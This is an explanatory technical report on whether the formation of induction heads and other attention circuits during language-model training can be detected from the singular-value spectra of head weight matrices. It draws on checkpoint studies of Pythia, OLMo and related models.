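# Detecting the formation of induction heads and other circuits from weight spectra during training

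## What are induction heads, and what is a weight spectrum?

An induction head is a component of a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models) that continues patterns from earlier in a text. If a news story has mentioned "Marta Kowalczyk" once, an induction head raises the probability of "Kowalczyk" the next time "Marta" comes up. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described these heads, in very small models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that, in models of many sizes, they form in a narrow window early in training, when the models also gain most of their ability to predict late parts of a text better than early parts.

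A weight spectrum is a list of numbers, called singular values, that summarises one of a network's weight matrices. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and anyone who has the checkpoints can compute their spectra without running the model. The question is whether the formation of an induction head, or of another such mechanism (a "circuit"), changes those numbers in a recognisable way. No published study appears to have compared rank changes in individual heads with labels showing which are induction heads, so much of the answer must come from related evidence.

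### The parts of an attention head

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It starts by turning each token into a vector of d_model numbers. This is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. At the end, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Because the vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, it can hold several pieces of information about one position in different subspaces, and induction depends on this.

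Attention layers move information between positions, and each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies x_i, the stream at position i, by three weight matrices to get a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i, each only d_head numbers long. It takes the dot product of the query at position i with the keys at position i and all earlier positions, and a softmax turns those products into positive weights that sum to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head then uses these weights to average the values, and an output matrix W_O expands the average back to d_model numbers and adds it to the stream at position i.

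The dot product of a query and a key is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so the query and key matrices act only through their product. The same is true of the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues named the two products the QK matrix and the OV matrix. QK determines where information moves from, and OV determines what information moves (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*). The sizes below are for GPT-2 small, an open model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

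| Matrix | Formula | Shape | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value weights | W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 |
| Output weights | W_O | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 |
| QK matrix | W_Qᵀ W_K | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 |
| OV matrix | W_O W_V | d_model × d_model | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 |

The products are large matrices, but each is formed through a 64-dimensional space, so neither can use more than 64 independent directions. They are also more reliable to study than their factors, because doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K changes both factors but not the QK matrix or the head's behaviour.

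### The induction circuit, step by step

Suppose token A appears at position 5 of a text, token B at position 6, and A again at position 20. The model must now predict the token at position 21. Two attention heads in different layers, together called the induction circuit, lead it to predict B.

At position 6, the previous-token head in the earlier layer attends almost entirely to position 5, because its QK matrix gives a high score to the immediately preceding position. Its OV matrix copies the identity of the token at position 5 into the stream at position 6, in a separate subspace from the one that holds B's identity. The stream at position 6 then encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

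The induction head is in a later layer and acts at position 20. Its query comes from the current token, A. Its keys come from the subspace the previous-token head wrote to, so the key at position 6 represents A even though the token there is B. The query matches this key, so the head attends from position 20 to position 6. The OV matrix then reads B's identity from position 6 and writes it at position 20 in a direction that raises the logit of B.

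Induction heads work because the key at each position describes the token before it. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the output of one head goes into the keys of another. A model with a single attention layer has no induction heads because it has no earlier head to shift the keys. When the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads they examined attend to the start of the text and do almost nothing.

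The rule holds for almost any A and B. Olsson and colleagues stress that the heads run a simple algorithm rather than storing a table of common word pairs, so they define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where learned word statistics can't help. They chose a behavioural definition partly because analysing the weights directly is much harder in large models with MLP layers, which process each position by itself. Any signal from the weights therefore has to be checked against a label that comes from running the model.

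An induction circuit has at least two heads and can have more. After correcting a software error in one diagram, Elhage and colleagues found that two of the induction heads in their two-layer model draw on both the previous-token head and a head that attends to the last several tokens. Models that store position information in the residual stream can build induction in a different way. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports an induction circuit of three to six heads in every model tested, from 51 million to 7 billion parameters. Switching off those heads damaged the behaviour far more than switching off random heads from the same layers. Detecting the formation of an induction circuit therefore means detecting a change in a handful of heads out of a hundred or more.

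### Singular values

Any matrix can be split into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). This is called the singular value decomposition. The stretching factors are the singular values, usually listed from largest to smallest as σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The matrix turns the sphere of all vectors of length one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. Each singular value σ_k has an input direction v_k and an output direction u_k.

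For the two matrices of a head, the decomposition has a concrete meaning:

- OV: W_OV x = Σ σ_k u_k (v_k · x). The head picks out the part of the stream that lies along v_k, multiplies it by σ_k, and writes the result along u_k.
- QK: x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j). Attention from position i to position j rises when the stream at i lies along u_k while the stream at j lies along v_k, and σ_k says by how much.

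The directions can sometimes be translated into words. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) decomposes the OV matrices of heads in the open models GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B and matches the singular vectors to the tokens they most resemble.

A weight spectrum includes the σ's but not the directions. A matrix that leaves every vector unchanged has all its singular values equal to 1, but so does any rotation. The spectrum therefore shows how many directions a head uses and how strongly, but it can't be used to distinguish a head that copies tokens from one that swaps them for others. Elhage and colleagues tested for copying with eigenvalues instead, which do reflect whether a matrix preserves a vector's direction.

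### Effective rank and stable rank

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. It is of little use for following training because a head with random starting weights already has the full rank of 64, and a direction with a singular value near zero counts as much as any other. A tiny perturbation can therefore change the rank. Researchers want a soft count in which weak directions count for less.

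Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed one for signal processing. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to one. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is large when they are even and zero when a single share takes everything. Then take the exponential:

effective rank = exp(H)

The exponential turns the entropy back into a number of directions, because k equal singular values have entropy ln k, and the exponential of that is k. Effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. Rotating the matrix or multiplying it by a constant does not change its effective rank, so a head whose weights all grow by the same factor keeps the same value.

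Stable rank compares the whole spectrum with its largest member:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Stable rank and effective rank both lie between 1 and the ordinary rank, and neither depends on the matrix's overall scale. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives the example of a matrix whose singular values halve at each step (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). Its stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however large the matrix is, while its effective rank approaches 4 as the matrix grows.

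For the spectrum (1, 1, 1, 1), every share is a quarter, and effective rank and stable rank both equal 4. For (7, 1, 1, 1), the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, and the effective rank is about 2.56. The squares add up to 52, and dividing by the largest square, 49, gives a stable rank of about 1.06. The three weak directions add about 1.56 to the effective rank but only 0.06 to the stable rank, by which the matrix has almost a single direction.

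Ipsen and Saibaba also prove that the stable rank of a product can exceed that of either factor, which cannot happen with ordinary rank. For example, a matrix that stretches four axes by (7, 1, 1, 1) has stable rank 1.06, and one that stretches the same axes by (1, 7, 7, 7) has stable rank 3.02. Their product stretches every axis by 7, so its stable rank is 4. Its effective rank also exceeds that of either factor. Measuring W_Q and W_K separately therefore does not reveal the spectrum of the QK matrix. Some training studies have only separate measurements. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), for instance, follows the four projection matrices of each layer over 30,000 steps.

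### One name, several formulas

Papers define "effective rank" differently. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, squares the singular values before computing the shares, as earlier work on small networks did, and notes that this departs from Roy and Vetterli. Xu uses the same squared formula but calls it the "participation ratio". In physics that name usually means (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, and Truong lists participation ratio and effective rank as separate measures. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* counts the singular values needed to reach 99 per cent of the spectral energy, and *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) does the same with thresholds such as 90 per cent of the variance. In *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025), the term means a ratio that amounts to the stable rank. Other work leaves out the exponential and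 reports the entropy itself, as "spectral entropy" or, in the documentation of the Python package entropy, as "SVD entropy" in bits.

The table applies these formulas to the two spectra above and to a third, (7, 4, 0, 0). Energy here means the sum of the squared singular values.

| Measure | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (7, 1, 1, 1) | (7, 4, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rank | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Effective rank (Roy and Vetterli) | 4 | 2.56 | 1.93 |
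| Entropy alone, in bits | 2 | 1.36 | 0.95 |
| Effective rank from squared values | 4 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Participation ratio, physics formula | 4 | 1.12 | 1.59 |
| Stable rank | 4 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| Values needed for 90% of the energy | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Values needed for 99% of the energy | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If training changed a head's singular values from (7, 1, 1, 1) to (7, 4, 0, 0), Roy and Vetterli's original effective rank would fall by a quarter, while the version computed from squared values would rise by about a third. Two papers could therefore correctly report opposite changes in "effective rank" for the same weights. Squaring shrinks the contribution of weak directions, so the squared measures depend mainly on the largest singular values, while Roy and Vetterli's version is also sensitive to the smaller ones.

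Measures of rank do not always conflict like this on real spectra. In Truong's networks, trained on modular addition, the rank of the embedding matrix kept falling after the network had learned to generalise, according to three measures. It fell about 2.5-fold by effective rank computed from squared values, 2.2-fold by participation ratio, and 1.4- to 1.7-fold by stable rank. Below, "effective rank" means Roy and Vetterli's version unless otherwise stated.

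### Why look at the weights alone

A signal is data-free if it comes from the weights without any input to the model. Such signals can take little computation. Xu observes that researchers usually find circuits by disabling heads in a finished model and checking what gets worse, which requires running the model again for each check. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so each checkpoint has 288 QK and OV matrices, but each decomposition is a small calculation because of the 64-dimensional bottleneck in each head. Computing a spectrum also requires no access to the training text, and the result does not depend on which sentences somebody chose as a test. Yamagiwa and colleagues work from weights to avoid that dependence.

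More importantly, searching for a circuit by ablation requires naming a behaviour first. This is easy for induction heads, because their behaviour is well known and can be tested with a batch of random tokens. The reason to use weight spectra is to find mechanisms that nobody has yet thought to test for, and induction heads are useful for checking such a method against a known answer.

Some spectral methods depend on input data as well as weights. Xu's own signal, for example, uses the singular values of a head's outputs on a fixed batch of text. Spectra computed from data can differ greatly from weight spectra. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* compares the two head by head in five language models. In the three with a head dimension of 128, the heads' attention scores on passages from Dickens, Darwin and other authors needed only 10 or 11 components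 to reach the variance threshold, while the corresponding weight matrices needed 66 to 75. A head can thus behave simply on ordinary text even though the spectrum of its weights is nearly flat.

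## How is the moment an induction head forms established from data?

Researchers date the formation of an induction head by running each checkpoint on text and scoring the results. Some scores measure where a head attends and others measure how well the whole model predicts, and the two kinds do not always give the same date.

### Scores for heads and for whole models

The prefix-matching score measures whether a head attends where an induction head should. The usual test text is a string of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. At position 60 the model meets the token it saw at position 10, so an induction head should attend to position 11. The score is the share of its attention that the head gives to this target, averaged over the second copy. For a string of n tokens, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*,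 write it as

prefix-matching score = (1/n) Σ α(i, i − (n − 1)), summed from i = n + 1 to 2n

where α(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

A head can score high on the attention test without copying the token it attends to, so Olsson and colleagues also require that the head's output raise that token's logit. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads passed the attention test but lowered the logit, so they were not induction heads.

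Dating the whole circuit also requires the previous-token score, which is the average attention from each position to the one before it. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu converts both scores to selectivity, the ratio of a head's attention on the target to what the target would get if the head spread its attention evenly. A head joins the induction circuit at a ratio of 50 and the previous-token circuit at 100. The printed formula caps the ratio at about 255 for Xu's 256-token sequences, but Xu reports previous-token values above a million. The code must therefore use a different baseline from the formula, so a ratio of 50 can't be converted into a share of attention.

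The in-context-learning score describes the whole model. It is the average loss on the 500th token of many texts minus the average loss on the 50th, where loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A score of −0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, in geometric average.

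"In-context learning" more often means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which is different from what the in-context-learning score measures. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled induction heads in 12 models while leaving intact the heads that mattered most for such tasks. In models above a billion parameters, accuracy on the tasks fell about as little as when they disabled random heads. The score can help show when induction heads form, but it does not show when few-shot learning appears.

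### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference in loss between early and late tokens in their full-scale models (13 million to 13 billion parameters) grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, then stayed there. The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window. The training loss, which normally falls more and more slowly, briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in the curve. Smaller models changed in the same way at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, except those with a single layer, which showed no bump.

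The models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* changed as expected from induction. They got better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times, and worse at "Mrs Potter", because each earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

Events that coincide need not have the same cause, so Olsson and colleagues also moved the event. In what they called the "smeared key" design, each head has a trainable number that mixes the key at a position with the key at the position before:

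new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}, with s between 0 and 1

The key at position j can then carry information about the preceding token without a previous-token head. With this change, even one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The team also disabled heads one at a time in the small models. In those without MLP layers, almost all of the in-context-learning score depended on the induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training.

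The causal evidence is good for small models, but Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. They also suggest that the window may be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, with induction as one result among several. If so, a change in the weight spectra during the window could reflect other combinations of heads. In the small models, the learning rate was also still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, partway through the change. Olsson and colleagues also plotted one quantity taken from the weights, the trace of a term in the QK matrix.

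### How closely the saved checkpoints bracket the event

Olsson and colleagues saved their small models every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, which is often enough to follow the change as it happens. For the full-scale models they had only 14 or 15 snapshots, each at double the step number of the last. In the models of up to 16 layers, consecutive snapshots fell at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one was inside the window in which induction heads formed. Olsson and colleagues count this as a weakness.

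Most outside researchers rely on Pythia, a family of open models released with 154 checkpoints each. The checkpoints include the untrained weights, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousandth step to 143,000. One step covers about 2.1 million tokens. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) measured the induction selectivity of heads in the one-billion-parameter model, Pythia 1B. At step 512, the head that would end up strongest had a selectivity ratio of only 3.9. At step 1,000, the model's top head had a ratio of 125. Induction heads therefore appeared by about step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, and most of the change happened between these two neighbouring checkpoints.

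Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so a change in its weight spectra that came 100 steps before the attention pattern would look simultaneous with it. Researchers who want to measure shorter lead times have to train their own models and save checkpoints more often.

The date also depends on the rule for choosing it. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments (flat, rising, then flat) to a model's best prefix-matching score and date emergence to the start of the rise. Xu dates it to when a head crosses the threshold of 50, which comes later. Olsson and colleagues mark an interval based on how fast the in-context-learning score changes. A weight signal that rises halfway through the transition would come after the event by Aoyama's rule but might come before it by Xu's.

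Accuracy gives an even later date. Aoyama and colleagues measured how often a model's top guess on a repeated sequence was correct, and this improved slightly later than the attention scores did. Because accuracy counts only the top guess, it does not change if the correct token climbs from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second.

### What sets the date

Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size (the number of sequences per step) and the context length (the number of tokens per sequence). With six Pythia models added, they had 35 dated events, and they fitted a formula for the step U at which induction heads begin to form:

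U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Here B is the batch size, C is the context length, and T is a constant of about 570,000. Doubling the batch size makes the onset occur after about 23 per cent fewer steps but about 55 per cent more tokens, because each step uses twice as many tokens. Model size made no measurable difference. Predicted and observed onsets, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. The formula also explained most of the variation in onset among models left out of the fit.

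For Pythia, which trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives an onset near step 400. This agrees with the ratios of 3.9 at step 512 and 125 at step 1,000, but some agreement is expected because Pythia models were among those used to fit the formula.

The formula is less accurate for Olsson and colleagues' small models, which were trained on about a million tokens per step in contexts of 8,192 tokens. It predicts an onset at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, well before the observed 1 to 3 billion. Aoyama and colleagues did not fit the formula to contexts that long, and they suspect that it fails there, where a head has more positions to search. The slow rise of the learning rate may also have delayed the onset.

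The training text affects whether induction heads form and how strong they become. Aoyama and colleagues describe the text by its frequency, the share of positions at which a token from earlier in the context reappears, and its reliability, how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. They trained 60 models on text generated with chosen values of both. When 10 per cent of tokens were repeats, heads formed if reliability was 30 per cent or more but not if it was 10 per cent. Overall, reliability affected the final prefix-matching score more than twice as strongly as frequency. In a separate experiment on natural text, more passages with repeated pairs made the score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when it began to rise.

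The onset varied little between random seeds, with a typical spread of at most about 16 per cent in six settings with three seeds each. Since batch size and context length are known before training starts, a weight signal that only indicated an onset around step 400 for Pythia would add nothing to the formula. To be useful, the signal would have to identify which heads are changing or predict differences between individual runs.

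### A signal from activations that comes before the attention pattern

Xu's study of when circuits form is the closest published work to a test on weight spectra. It covers three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Pythia was trained on the Pile. Xu lists DCLM, a web corpus, as the training data for the other two, but OLMo 1B's model card names a different collection, Dolma. Xu took ten checkpoints per model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, though the paper's list of limitations gives eight for OLMoE.

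At each checkpoint, Xu ran the model on 2,000 random sequences that each contain a pair of tokens, A and B, once and end with A again. A head's outputs at that last position form a matrix with 2,000 rows. The matrix's effective rank, computed from squared singular values, is close to 1 if the head's output is nearly the same for every sequence, and higher if the output varies between sequences in many directions. The table tracks L4·H4, the head that ends up strongest in Pythia 1B.

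| Step | Tokens (billions) | Effective rank of the head's outputs | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.07 | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.29 | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 10,000 | 20.97 | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 143,000 | 299.89 | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The outputs had spread over many directions by step 256, when the head still attended to the induction target less than chance. In all ten final induction heads Xu examined across the three models, effective rank likewise rose one or two checkpoints before selectivity passed 50. In previous-token heads, effective rank did not rise before selectivity.

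Xu reports a twelvefold lead in tokens for L4·H4, from 0.54 to 6.29 billion. Much of that comes from the choice of checkpoints, since there were none between steps 512 and 3,000. Some head in the model had passed the threshold by step 1,000, and if L4·H4 had too, its lead was between twofold and fourfold.

Effective rank also rises in heads that go on to do other things, so the signal is not specific to induction heads. Xu acknowledges that ranking heads by effective rank puts many of these other heads above the induction heads. At step 256, L4·H4 was evidently responding to something in the text, but it was not yet performing induction. The study does not report how many heads showed an early rise and never became selective. Anyone using the rise as an alarm would need that number first.

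Xu also briefly examined the weights, using the stable rank, participation ratio and largest singular value of each head's output matrix W_O. Across 640 heads, those with more varied outputs tended to have a higher stable rank (a rank correlation of 0.32). None of the weight measures predicted induction selectivity well, with correlations of at most 0.29 in absolute value. This is only weak evidence against a simple link, because W_O alone does not give the spectrum of the OV matrix and contains no information about QK. A correlation over hundreds of heads could also easily miss something distinctive in the three or four that perform induction.

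The three models also differed in when they developed attention sinks, which are heads that send most of their attention to the first token whatever the text. OLMo had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of its heads until 264 billion, about 11 times as many tokens. OLMoE reached the same two points at 20 and 419 billion tokens, a ratio of about 21. Its ratio may be larger, because its first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens and the induction heads could have formed earlier. In Pythia, the first sinks and the first induction heads appeared at the same sampled checkpoint.

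In OLMo, sinks went from 7 to 70 per cent of all heads between neighbouring sampled checkpoints. By the end of training, sinks made up more than half the heads in every model, while induction circuits had only three or four heads. If sinks leave a mark on the weights, it would be much easier to see in a spectrum averaged over a layer than the formation of induction heads would be.

The date for OLMo's induction heads deserves some caution. Aoyama and colleagues left the OLMo models out because they expected induction heads to have formed before the earliest public checkpoint. Xu's test is harder than theirs because it repeats a single pair of tokens among random ones instead of a 50-token string, which may explain part of the disagreement. The figures in Xu's study also conflict in places. One table shows a third of Pythia's final circuit in place by 0.5 billion tokens, but according to the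 text, no head passes the threshold until about 6 billion.

### Heads that stop being induction heads

The set of induction heads changes during training, so following the weights of the finished model's induction heads back through the checkpoints does not work. For each model, Xu compared the heads that passed the induction test when the first ones appeared with those that passed at the end. Only 29 to 33 per cent of the heads that passed at either point passed at both. In OLMo this was because more heads passed the test later, but in Pythia and OLMoE some heads also lost the induction pattern. OLMoE's two strongest early heads fell from ratios of 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165.

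Xu then disabled the heads that had lost the pattern, to see whether they still contributed to induction. The answer depended on what they had become:

- Pythia's three had turned into attention sinks. Disabling them cost 10.2 percentage points of accuracy on the induction test when they first appeared and nothing at the end of training.
- OLMoE's two strongest had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. Disabling one of them still cost 3.1 points at the end.

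The second loss is large relative to OLMoE's final accuracy, which was only 4.8 per cent on this difficult test. A third OLMoE head attended to duplicates throughout training and never passed the induction test, but disabling it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with about half a point for random heads in the same layer. The standard induction circuit has no such head, but Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a variant in GPT-2 that does. In this variant, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that copy. Whether or not OLMoE works this way, the attention test alone misses heads that induction depends on.

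Some induction heads later take on a different function. Yin and Steinhardt studied function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. To find them, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. During training, many heads that began with high induction scores lost them as their function-vector scores rose. They saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

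A test of weight spectra that used labels from the final checkpoint could therefore reject real detections and accept false ones. If the spectrum of OLMoE's strongest early head changed as that head formed, the final labels would count the change as a false alarm. A head recruited late would already be labelled an induction head at checkpoints where it was doing something else, so an unrelated early change in its weights could be mistaken for a long advance warning. Labels from another training run would also be unreliable. When Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times to retrieve a code word, each run used different heads. A fair test has to score every head at every checkpoint of the same run and use ablation to confirm which heads the behaviour depends on.

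## How is a head's spectrum computed from a checkpoint, and what would chance produce?

Computing a head's spectrum means cutting the head's weights out of the layer's matrices, folding in the layer-normalisation gains, multiplying the weights in pairs, and finding the singular values of the products. These values are hard to interpret without knowing what random weights of the same shape would give. The examples below mostly use Pythia 1.4B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, a width (d_model) of 2,048 and a head size (d_head) of 128.

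### From saved weights to singular values

Pythia stores the query, key and value weights of a whole layer in one matrix of 6,144 rows, grouped by head. The first 128 rows are the first head's query weights, the next 128 its key weights, and the next 128 its value weights. Taking the first 2,048 rows as the layer's query weights would therefore mix all three kinds. Each head's output weights are 128 columns of a separate matrix.

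In models with grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of key and value weights. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads*, a draft blog post covering 14 models, copies the shared key weights to each query head before multiplying them with the query weights. Each head then has its own QK matrix, but a change in the shared key weights affects every QK matrix in the group.

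The next step concerns layer normalisation, which the model applies to the residual stream before each attention layer. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. The gains do not depend on the input, so they belong with the weights. With the gains on the diagonal of a matrix G, the products become:

QK = G W_Qᵀ W_K G

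OV = W_O W_V G

OV has a gain on one side only, because the head adds its output directly to the residual stream. All gains start at 1, so folding them in makes no difference at step 0, but it can later. If training doubled one gain and halved the matching columns of W_Q, W_K and W_V, the head would behave as before, but the spectra of the raw products would change. Published analyses often leave the gains out; for example, *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a draft post in the same series, defines the QK matrix as W_Qᵀ W_K alone. The standard deviation differs from token to token, so no data-free method can include the division by it, but that division only rescales the vector.

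The QK matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, and at most 128 of its singular values are nonzero. *spectral taxonomy of qk circuits in transformer models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, avoids decomposing the large matrix by decomposing the two thin factors first:

W_Q = A_Q S_Q B_Qᵀ and W_K = A_K S_K B_Kᵀ

Here S_Q and S_K hold the 128 singular values of each factor, A_Q and A_K are 128 × 128 rotations, and B_Q and B_K have perpendicular columns of length one. (To include the gains, start from W_Q G and W_K G.) Multiplying gives:

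W_Qᵀ W_K = B_Q M B_Kᵀ, where M = S_Q A_Qᵀ A_K S_K

The two B matrices preserve lengths, so M has the same nonzero singular values as the full product. Since M is only 128 × 128, the computation takes roughly a hundredth of the arithmetic, and according to the post, rounding errors also matter less. The same method works for OV. Together, the 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B contain 118,272 QK and OV matrices.

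### Why the product is the right object

The 128 coordinates of a query or key have no meaning of their own. Take any invertible 128 × 128 matrix T, replace W_K with T W_K, and replace W_Q with (Tᵀ)⁻¹ W_Q. In the product, T cancels:

W_Qᵀ T⁻¹ T W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

In a model without rotary encoding, the spectra of the query and key matrices can change completely while every attention score stays the same, provided any biases change in the same way as the matrices.

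Suppose a head of size 2 has query and key matrices whose singular values are all 1, so each factor has an effective rank of 2. If T stretches the first axis tenfold and shrinks the second tenfold, the singular values of each factor become 10 and 0.1, and its effective rank falls to about 1.06. The QK matrix still has an effective rank of 2. A researcher tracking W_Q and W_K separately would report that the head had collapsed to a single direction, although its behaviour had not changed.

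Every choice of T gives the same loss on the training data, but the choice still affects how training proceeds. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying a head's query weights by a constant and dividing its key weights by the same constant divides the query gradients by that constant and multiplies the key gradients by it. A ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore differ between two models that compute the same function. The value and output weights can also be transformed by any such T without changing the function, so their product, OV, is likewise the right matrix to analyse.

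### What the product omits in rotary models

GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream, where a QK matrix can read it. Pythia uses rotary position encoding, as do Llama and Mistral. Before comparing a query with a key, the model groups their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the distance between the two tokens, Δ = i − j, affects the result. If R(Δ) is the combined rotation, the matrix that sets the score is W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, splits it in two:

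W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K + W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K

The plain product is only the first term. It gives the exact score when a token attends to itself (Δ = 0).

The second term can matter a great deal. For example, a head might use a single pair of coordinates that rotates by one radian per token, with queries that point one radian ahead of its keys. The rotation aligns them at distance 1, where the score is highest, while the score at distance 0 is only cos(1), or 54 per cent, of that maximum. The head therefore favours the previous token, but the plain product doesn't show this preference.

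Rotary encoding also restricts the change of basis. T now cancels only if it commutes with every R(Δ), which leaves one rotation and one rescaling per coordinate pair, as Bento shows. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for compressing models, is subject to the same limit on rotations. Two rotary heads can therefore have the same plain product and still attend differently. The restriction doesn't apply to the OV matrix. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) finds that the value and output weights still allow any invertible change of basis.

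The rotation has a milder effect in Pythia because the model rotates only a quarter of each head's coordinates, 32 of 128 in the 1.4B model. Researchers can also insert the rotation into the small matrix, as S_Q A_Qᵀ R(Δ) A_K S_K, and compute a spectrum for each of several distances Δ with little extra computation.

The QK spectrum does not capture the biases that Pythia adds to its queries and keys. With rotary position embeddings, the query bias and key bias together add a term to the attention score that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. A Pythia head could in principle learn to attend to the previous token entirely through its biases, with no change in its QK spectrum.

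Induction heads seem to be less affected than most. Bento measures how large the position-dependent term is relative to the plain product:

ρ = average over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, … of ‖W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K‖² / ‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖²

The double bars with the square denote the sum of squared entries. In four rotary models without biases, from 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores had lower ρ, with rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were all in the lowest 7 to 30 per cent of ρ values. Low ρ makes sense for heads that match tokens by content at any distance, and it means the plain product describes them better than it describes most heads. Bento used only finished models, so the result doesn't show whether ρ falls when an induction head forms. Since ρ is a ratio, a head can also have a low ρ because its plain product is large.

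### The spectrum of an untrained head

At the start of training, W_Q and W_K contain independent random numbers. The Marchenko-Pastur law, published in 1967, describes the singular values of one large random matrix. If the matrix has n rows, m ≥ n columns, and entries of variance 1/m, its singular values fill the range from 1 − √c to 1 + √c, where c = n/m. Researchers call this range the bulk and its upper end the bulk edge. For one head's W_Q or W_K in Pythia 1.4B, c is 128/2,048, or 1/16, so the bulk runs from 0.75 to 1.25.

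The bulk of the QK product is wider. The standard rule for multiplying independent random matrices gives the squares of its two edges as the values of (1 + z)(1 + cz)²/z at the two roots of 2cz² + cz − 1 = 0. With c = 1/16, the singular values run from about 0.66 to 1.37. The table gives the summary measures for very large matrices of these proportions, scaled to a head size of 128. The values for a real head differ by about 1 per cent.

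| Measure | 128 equal values | One random factor | Random QK or OV matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of singular values | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.66 to 1.37 |
| Effective rank | 128 | 127 | 126 |
| Participation ratio, physics formula | 128 | 120 | 114 |
| Stable rank | 128 | 82 | 68 |

An untrained head has a nearly flat spectrum and an effective rank close to the maximum. Its stable rank is about half the maximum because stable rank depends on the largest singular value, so a stable rank of 68 in a trained head of this size would not be evidence of learning.

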